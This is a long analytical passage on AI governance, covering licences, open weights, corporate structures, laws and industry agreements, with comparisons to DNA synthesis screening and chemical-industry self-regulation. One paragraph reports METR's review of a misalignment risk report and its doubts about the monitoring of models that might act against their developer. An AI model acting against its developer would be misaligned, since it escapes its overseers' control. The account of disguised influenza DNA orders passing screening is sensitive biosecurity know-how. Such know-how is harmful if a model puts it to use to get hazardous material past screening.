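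Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that people had used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway, as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce. To enforce the licence, Meta would have had to find out who was using the model, identify the right defendant and win in a court with jurisdiction over the Chinese armed forces.

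Licences probably work better on users with something to lose. A company with lawyers won't want to build a product on a model it has no right to use, and a website that hosts models can cite the licence when it removes an abusive version. There is little systematic evidence on how often either happens. But a user who dislikes one model's licence can choose a model with a different one. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows practically any use.

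### The case for open models

Open-weight developers reply that closed models carry their own danger. The French company Mistral has argued since its first release in 2023 that open models offer an alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly. If a few companies own the only powerful models, they decide who may use them and for what, and a government that controls those companies decides for everyone. On this view, a developer that publishes its weights accepts some extra misuse in exchange for protection against the abuse of concentrated power.

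Tse and colleagues make the argument in more detail. They say open weights let new companies compete with rich ones, poorer countries adapt models to their own languages, outside researchers check what developers claim, and defenders run the models on their own machines without asking permission. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, draws the same lesson from his company's experience. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that he thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos, who thinks companies shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

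The argument about power is strongest for ordinary capabilities, where the benefits are broad and one more open model adds little danger. It is weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous skill, because that release raises *c* for every blocked attacker. A developer could address both points by publishing most of its models and withholding the few that would extend what an attacker can do. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, with more openness for models that developers can show are safe. But they note that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

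The Pentagon dispute can support either side. A government put pressure on a company that controls access to a powerful model, which is the risk Mistral warns about. But Anthropic could object to mass surveillance only because the military needed its permission. If equally good weights had been free to download, the Defense Department could have used them for surveillance or weapons without asking any developer.

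## Can good intentions be made binding?

Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms because its leaders were willing to lose the business. Other leaders might have signed. Good intentions can disappear when leaders leave, change their minds or come under enough pressure, so some developers have tried to bind themselves by giving other people the power to object. This works only if those people find out about a decision in time and want to stop it, and if the company can't easily overrule or replace them.

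### Benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to promote its stockholders' interests, but directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh other people's interests and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

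Only stockholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance. A hospital that lost its patients' records to a hacker using Claude could not sue on this ground. In a listed company, the stockholders suing need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a company worth $1 trillion, $2 million buys 0.0002%, so a wealthy critic could buy enough to qualify. Even then, the critic would probably lose, because the law protects directors who were well informed, had no personal interest in the decision and did not act absurdly.

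Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that benefit corporation status allows directors to balance public and private interests but doesn't make them accountable to anyone except stockholders. A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024.

The legal form is mainly useful as a defence against stockholder lawsuits. If a stockholder had sued Anthropic for withholding Claude Mythos Preview, the directors could have pointed to the company's public purpose. But the directors of an ordinary company could have argued that a scandal would cost more than the lost sales, and a court would probably have accepted that too. The legal form has therefore probably not changed any decision about misuse.

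### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Trust to provide the accountability that the legal form lacks. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who helped Anthropic design the Trust, explains that it would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The Trust now elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, which lets them elect the other three.

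The Trust's power depends on the decision, so two differing accounts of it are both partly right. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes an opaque body that can stop company decisions, while *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the securities filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The first three rows below come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the others come from its securities filing and press reports on that filing.

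| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's risks are acceptable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | They inform the board and the Trust afterwards |
| The same, when the case relies heavily on the danger from other developers' models | The same two people | The board and the Trust must both approve |
| Changes to the policy | The board | The chief executive and the officer propose them, and the board consults the Trust |
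| Four directors | The Trust | Employees may get a vote on one of the four |
| Three directors | The founders | Other stockholders, if the founders can't agree |

The second row matters most for misuse. If Anthropic wanted to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen, it might argue that an open-weight model already gave the same help. Under the policy, the trustees could refuse to accept that argument, and they own no shares that could lose value if they did. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so it could remove this veto even if the trustees objected. To restore it, the Trust would have to replace directors.

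According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat, or the Trust's removal of that director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote. In a serious dispute, the Trust would therefore control three seats and the founders three, and employees could decide the seventh. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on the nominating committee.

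The Trust hasn't always used the power it has. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that the Trust had filled only three of its four board seats. Its appointees therefore made up half of a six-member board, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The agreement that governs the Trust was still not public. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, said that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The founders' special share has since reduced the danger from ordinary stockholders, but by giving the founders more power.

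The trustees' expertise is another limit. They include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, a national security specialist and a Harvard physicist, and their chair comes from global health. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be well placed to notice that a chief executive is misleading them, but they are less likely to notice that a classifier's test set is too easy.

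There is no public example of the Trust changing a decision about misuse. It may have had some influence through its directors, two of whom make up the board's safety and risk committee. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release dangerous models. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been listed for only about two weeks, so nobody can know yet whether it would.

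### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it later set up a business to raise money, the nonprofit's directors kept control. On 17 November 2023 they used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

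OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but they had to reinstate him because staff and investors could take the company's value elsewhere. Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Anthropic's plan to let employees settle some disputes about directors therefore won't necessarily favour caution, especially now that its shares trade publicly.

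The crisis is poor evidence about misuse. Fortune says safety concerns were reportedly partly behind the dismissal, but Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust instead. The board's relationship with management does show how hard it can be to supervise a release. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

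In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. In October 2025 the business became a benefit corporation in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26%. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

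Formally, this is a stronger power over releases than Anthropic's Trust has, and a public official outside the company is party to the agreement. But Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to intervene if it disagrees. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which should make it easier for him to object. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, who attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

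The committee has not publicly used its power to stop a release because of misuse. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the committee has any effect, because companies that expect it to say no may change their plans first.

Private citizens have had little success in enforcing OpenAI's mission. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit purpose, but Fortune reports that a jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. If the attorneys general choose to act, they are therefore more likely than a founder to hold OpenAI to its promises.

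Some lawyers worry that a mission's guardians may have too much power. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School points to the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its members could damage the parent company and were hard to remove, and Fried calls the arrangement "ill-considered". The power that lets guardians resist commercial pressure also lets them resist justified criticism. That risk may be worth accepting to prevent catastrophic misuse, if the guardians control only a few decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model.

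### Codes of ethics and whistleblowers

Employees could hold a company to its mission without any special share. An easy way to encourage this is to give them a code of ethics. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the effect of such a code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations, such as discovering a problem their employer would prefer to hide. Some participants first saw the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and were told to consider it. Their answers did not differ noticeably from those of the control group.

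The participants faced imaginary dilemmas and risked nothing, so the experiment can't show how developers behave when a launch or their salary is at stake. It also can't rule out a small effect. Still, the result is a reason to expect little from a document that only reminds people to be good. A rule that blocks a launch until someone has approved a filter does more, because the launch stays blocked if an engineer does nothing.

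Whistleblower protection helps employees who already want to object. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and to someone outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command, and it promises to protect them from retaliation. The board receives a summary every quarter. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop people from raising safety concerns.

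Events at OpenAI in 2024 showed why such promises matter. Departing employees learned that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. After journalists revealed this, OpenAI released former staff from the agreements, which made it easier for them to speak about any danger, including misuse.

In the public case closest to misuse, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. He shared it with board members, and OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the memo was part of the reason, while OpenAI said his security concerns were not. It is unclear whether the memo improved the company's security.

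California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. The law may not protect an engineer who works on something else and overhears a worrying conversation, or someone who goes to a newspaper.

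### Outside reviewers

A company can let outsiders check its claims. On 20 October 2026, the research group METR published a review of a section of Anthropic's risk report. METR's findings show what an independent reviewer can add, but they are not evidence about how well Anthropic prevents misuse, because the section concerned misalignment, in which a model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

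Anthropic concluded in a report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. It also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made it think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of that version would have been too optimistic.

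METR could publish its criticism but had no power to delay a model. Anthropic selects its reviewers, but the Trust must approve them and they cannot have a financial interest in the company. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report both covers "highly capable" models, such as ones that could replace Anthropic's researchers, and omits important information from its public version. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases. Reviewing the biological weapons safeguards on the same terms could give outsiders a much better idea of whether those safeguards work, particularly if the reviewer saw the successful jailbreaks.

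Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it has followed its main procedures. The check can show that the required people signed a report, but it isn't meant to assess whether their conclusions were correct.

### Laws that enforce companies' own promises

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary practices into duties.

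| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
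| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The attorney general can sue a company that ignores its published framework or makes misleading statements about such risks.

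The company still sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards in its framework, and it can weaken them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this. A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that a court would enforce. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so breaking a promise in the policy may not break the law.

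The fines are also small. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. If a three-week delay would cost $390 million in sales, as in the earlier example, the fine alone would not persuade a profit-seeking company to wait. A lawsuit by the attorney general would bring bad publicity, which probably deters companies more than the fine does.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought it close to California's law. The final version does create an office to oversee developers.

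The EU's rules leave companies less discretion. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that such rules raise the minimum standard for everyone at once. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety section covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and bars companies from going ahead with a model if they find its risks unacceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety section, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can propose another way to comply.

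At Anthropic's current revenue, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. A company that expected to lose $390 million by waiting three weeks would do better to wait if it thought the chance of a $2 billion fine was more than about one in five. The EU's maximum fine would be lower for a company growing this fast, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. European officials can also order a company to withdraw a model. But they gained these powers only in August 2026, and nobody has yet shown that the rules have stopped a particular case of misuse.

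Under all of these laws, misuse can shift to models that regulators don't control. California's revenue threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a small company can publish a dangerous open-weight model. A regulator can fine a foreign developer that sells to local customers, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

### Agreements between developers

If companies acted together, none would have to fear that a rival would take the customers it refused. Felstead lists several ways to do this, including testing each other's models, reporting safety incidents to each other, sharing computing power for safety research, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a threshold. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March of that year to share information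 about risks, though they have published few details of how the sharing works.

Sharing information could help against misuse in particular. If Anthropic bans a group that is building malware and warns OpenAI, OpenAI may close the group's next account too. In the formula, this raises *n*, the share of blocked attackers who don't succeed elsewhere, which few of the other devices do. But privacy law limits what companies can tell each other about a customer, and the warning doesn't help if the group moves to an open-weight model.

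Companies say that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less, makes them wary of cooperating on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. Later that year, the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. He proposes new guidance, and laws modelled on existing protections for joint research and for sharing information.

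Fear of antitrust liability is a weak excuse for not warning a competitor about a jailbreak, which has no obvious connection with prices or output. It is a much better reason not to agree on a pause, because a joint promise to delay new models would limit output, and customers could sue over it even if the companies made it for the public's sake. Companies would therefore need the government's permission most for a pause, the agreement that would relieve the most competitive pressure.

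In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal arrangement in which an American-led body would test frontier models. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that American stockbrokers generally must join and that can fine or expel them. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September. Musk separately suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release.

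A standards body would have real power if it could keep unsafe models off the market, but if it only published test results, it would depend on customers and journalists to react. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside tests also need agreed measurements, a duty to fix the problems they find and clear responsibility for doing so, or they may become "a checkbox exercise". Companies would also have an incentive to write standards they already meet. Even those standards could reduce misuse if they required xAI to match the classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

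### The calls to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require.

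The support came with conditions. Amodei wanted companies to admit outside evaluators with "employee-like access", who could check whether they kept their commitments. Anthropic was willing to do this by itself, but, as Mowshowitz reads its securities filing, it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. In the filing, Anthropic also describes a business plan that relies on using AI to build better AI, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company can sincerely want a limit on how fast everyone develops AI and still go as fast as it can until there is one, but it doesn't have to give up anything to call for that limit until the others agree.

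The voluntary White House accord of 29 September did not meet the conditions. The chip company Nvidia and five developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed it and agreed to safety controls and audits. But Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model of three competing laboratories, the accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much as before by going faster. Even if every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

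The catastrophe Gan describes is a loss of control over AI, but audits may do more to prevent misuse. An auditor who finds that a company has no working filter on questions about pathogens can recommend one that barely slows the company down. The accord could therefore help to spread such safeguards. Without penalties, though, a company that ignored an auditor would risk only its reputation and its relations with the White House.

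Slowing AI development could give defenders more time, but if only American companies slowed down, Chinese open-weight models would come closer to the frontier and become more useful to attackers whom Anthropic or OpenAI had refused. This is a good reason to want an international agreement, but companies that don't want to slow down can also use it as an excuse.

Critics of these proposals, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Requirements that cost every company the same amount are hardest on small ones, though lawmakers can solve much of this problem by exempting small companies, as California did. A speed limit raises a different problem, because if nobody may train a better model for a year, the company with the best model keeps its lead for that year. The objection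 is a good reason to have an independent body set the limit, and to check whether it also restrains the leaders. But the danger may still be real, because a rule can be both necessary and profitable for the companies that asked for it.

### Do willing companies help rules to pass?

A well-meaning company might do more good by supporting a law than by improving its own safeguards, since a law also binds its less careful competitors. A rough test came in 2024, when California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including one that would generally have prevented the state from suing before any harm occurred. After Wiener accepted several of the changes, Anthropic said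 the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The next year Wiener proposed SB 53, which mostly required large developers to publish and follow the kind of framework they already had. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it. The endorsement probably helped, because it made it harder to argue that no AI company could accept the law. But SB 53 was also much weaker than the 2024 bill, which may better explain the different outcome. Even the most supportive of these companies had used its influence partly to reduce the 2024 bill's requirements.

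OpenAI's record is also mixed. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. The next month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose models like its own as high-risk by default, and that the draft law had moved toward its position. In September 2026, according to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal to require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators.

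Companies and their leaders also spend heavily on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. That gift is better evidence of goodwill than an endorsement, because Anthropic can't get the money back. But the company may also gain if the law forces its competitors to pay for safeguards it already has.

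## What happened in other industries that relied on voluntary restraint?

AI companies began making formal safety promises only in 2023, too recently to show how long voluntary restraint lasts. Some other industries have relied on it for decades. In others, companies changed hands, and researchers could see how stronger profit motives affected safety. The cases below resemble AI in different ways.

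| Case | Who does the harm | Is the worst harm rare? | What people measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | A customer who misuses the product | Yes | Whether companies shipped suspicious orders |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | The company | Serious accidents are rare, but pollution is constant | Emissions and accidents |
| Nuclear plants with new owners | The company | Yes | Warning signs, such as unplanned shutdowns |
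| Nursing homes with new owners | The company | No | Patients' deaths |
| Smith & Wesson (guns) | Someone who misuses the product | No | The company's sales |

### DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that scientists submit online, then ship it to them. Most customers want it for ordinary research, such as work on vaccines, but the same service could supply part of a dangerous virus. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes how this risk drew attention in 2006, when a reporter for *The Guardian* had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a flat in London.

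To screen a DNA order, a company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If it finds a match, it can ask what the DNA is for or contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. These steps resemble the classifiers and customer checks that AI developers use. They also have a similar drawback, since an innocent scientist may have to wait while the company checks.

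In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for screening orders. In their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, they put their share of global gene synthesis capacity at about 80%. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. According to EBRC, a company must show that it can screen orders before it joins, but nobody has to test it again afterwards.

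The consortium's members have screened orders for nearly two decades at their own expense. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) attributes the early adoption of screening to concerns about biosecurity, reputation and regulation, so goodwill is only part of the explanation. Still, the consortium is good evidence that competition doesn't always destroy a voluntary safeguard.

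The companies outside the consortium are a bigger problem. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cited an estimate that members had 80% of the market, so about one order in five probably went unscreened. Suppose members refused every dangerous order, and a buyer picked suppliers at random in proportion to market share. The buyer would have an 80% chance of being refused each time, but only an 11% chance of being refused ten times in a row. Wide coverage therefore gives little protection against a persistent buyer unless a refusal leads to an investigation.

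#### The influenza test

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, describe the best test of the voluntary system. With the knowledge of law enforcement, the researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and fragments of the gene for the poison ricin from some of them. They used a pseudonym and the address of an office with no laboratory. Thirty-six providers shipped fragments. Only one asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the purchase. That provider had noticed the ricin but sent the influenza fragments without comment.

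The test doesn't measure the risk of a pandemic. Each fragment was legal and harmless by itself, and a buyer would have needed considerable skill to produce a virus. The researchers also thought the 1918 virus was unlikely to cause a pandemic today, because related modern strains have given people some immunity. But they calculated that even a 10% chance of a pandemic would mean several million expected deaths.

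The shipments alone also couldn't show why the system had failed. A provider might have missed the dangerous sequence, much as an AI developer might decide to prevent misuse but fail to build a safeguard that works. Or it might have recognised the sequence and decided not to ask questions, in which case the AI parallel would be a developer whose good intentions didn't change its decision.

Several consortium members later said they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because they were legal. Some added that they couldn't ask for authorisation without losing customers to less careful companies. If so, they were willing to pay for screening but not to act on the result when that meant delaying a sale. AI companies have similarly kept classifiers that now cost little but weakened their promises to pause.

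Companies outside the consortium did worse. Edison and colleagues tested eight American ones again several weeks after law enforcement officers were supposed to have spoken to the companies about the first test. All eight shipped influenza fragments that the researchers had not disguised. None asked for authorisation, checked the buyer's identity or reported the order.

The test has some weaknesses. A company that has failed a security test has a reason to blame its competitors. The researchers didn't order from Chinese providers, which have an estimated 40% of the world market. Esvelt also helped create one of the free screening systems that the paper recommends. However, 36 companies still shipped the fragments, and these weaknesses don't explain why.

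IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* warns that screening will make up a growing share of DNA companies' costs as DNA gets cheaper to make. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, have become much cheaper to run. DNA companies may therefore need more goodwill each year to keep the same safeguard, while AI companies may need less.

#### From voluntary to mandatory screening

France provides a rough comparison between goodwill and law. In 2024, DNA providers learned that French rules already covered some fragments of dangerous pathogens, with criminal penalties. Edison and colleagues report, without giving figures, that many more of the providers serving French researchers then adopted screening tools, although the same companies had previously declined even free ones. This suggests that the main obstacle had been a lack of incentive.

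In 2026, the United States made screening mandatory for some purchases of synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the White House issued a policy on 5 November requiring anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test them by placing its own orders. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

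Buyers without federal money can still use any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that serves only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole market. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation of this kind, which would impose the same costs on their less careful competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such legislation could also favour large companies over small ones.

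Experts were cautiously positive about the November policy on synthetic DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work. Esvelt thinks that the policy will make misuse harder but that it leaves some key terms vague.

The European Union is considering a law that would require screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, while Britain has published voluntary guidance. China has no national rules, though two of its major providers, BGI and Tsingke, have joined the consortium. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American requirements could affect about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

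DNA synthesis is the closest of these cases to AI. A customer does the harm, some rivals take no precautions, and the worst outcome is so rare that nobody can measure safety by counting disasters. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are similar to open-weight models. But governments can restrict the use of these machines in a way they can't with open weights. The November policy requires new machines to refuse jobs that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

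The two industries also depend on each other. An attacker who gets biological advice from an AI model may still need to buy DNA, so good screening of DNA orders limits the damage when an AI safeguard fails. Edison and colleagues point out that developers of AI tools for biological design already assume better DNA safeguards will be in place. If the DNA companies also rely on AI developers to refuse dangerous requests, each industry may do less than it should.

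### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The DNA test shows how companies handled suspicious orders at a single point in time. The chemical industry's record covers many years, and researchers can use it to compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with those that didn't.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its more than 100 management practices covered areas such as preventing pollution and accidents. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described this approach as a "velvet glove,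 but no iron fist", and for years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. American law required these facilities to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

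Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. They had the most to improve, but membership could also help them look respectable without changing much. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. Compared with the late 1980s, the yearly rate of reduction in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members.

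The evidence that the programme did harm is weak. In an analysis that controlled for lasting differences between companies, members still improved more slowly relative to their sectors, but the result was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their early emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster than non-members.

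Responsible Care may still have helped the industry as a whole. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined, putting more pressure on them than on its own members. In that case, comparing only the two groups would make the programme look like a failure.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, re-examined the question using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Companies with rising emissions might have joined to protect their reputations, which would make the programme look worse than it was. To account for this, they used factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not have directly affected its plants' pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's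 toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. This estimate relies on those factors having no other effect on pollution, which nobody can fully verify.

Economists still disagree about whether voluntary programmes reduce pollution. Some consider them quite effective, and others argue just as firmly that they are useless or worse (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

The same programme seems to have done much better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its equipment, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A company therefore has a selfish reason to use what it learns from the programme about preventing explosions. If this explains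 the difference, voluntary restraint is less likely to prevent AI misuse, which, like pollution, mostly harms outsiders.

Responsible Care also resembles AI companies' safety frameworks in letting each company set its own goals. But an attacker refused by one AI company may use another's model, while a chemical company that cleans up its plant doesn't cause a competitor to start emitting the same pollutant. The chemical industry was also much easier to study because companies had to report their emissions every year. No law requires AI developers to publish a comparable count of successful misuse.

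### Nuclear plants after deregulation

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects its members' plants, and one scholar credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had two advantages over the chemical programme. Price regulation protected its members from much of the usual competition, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish any company that ignored the institute. The institute twice showed the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

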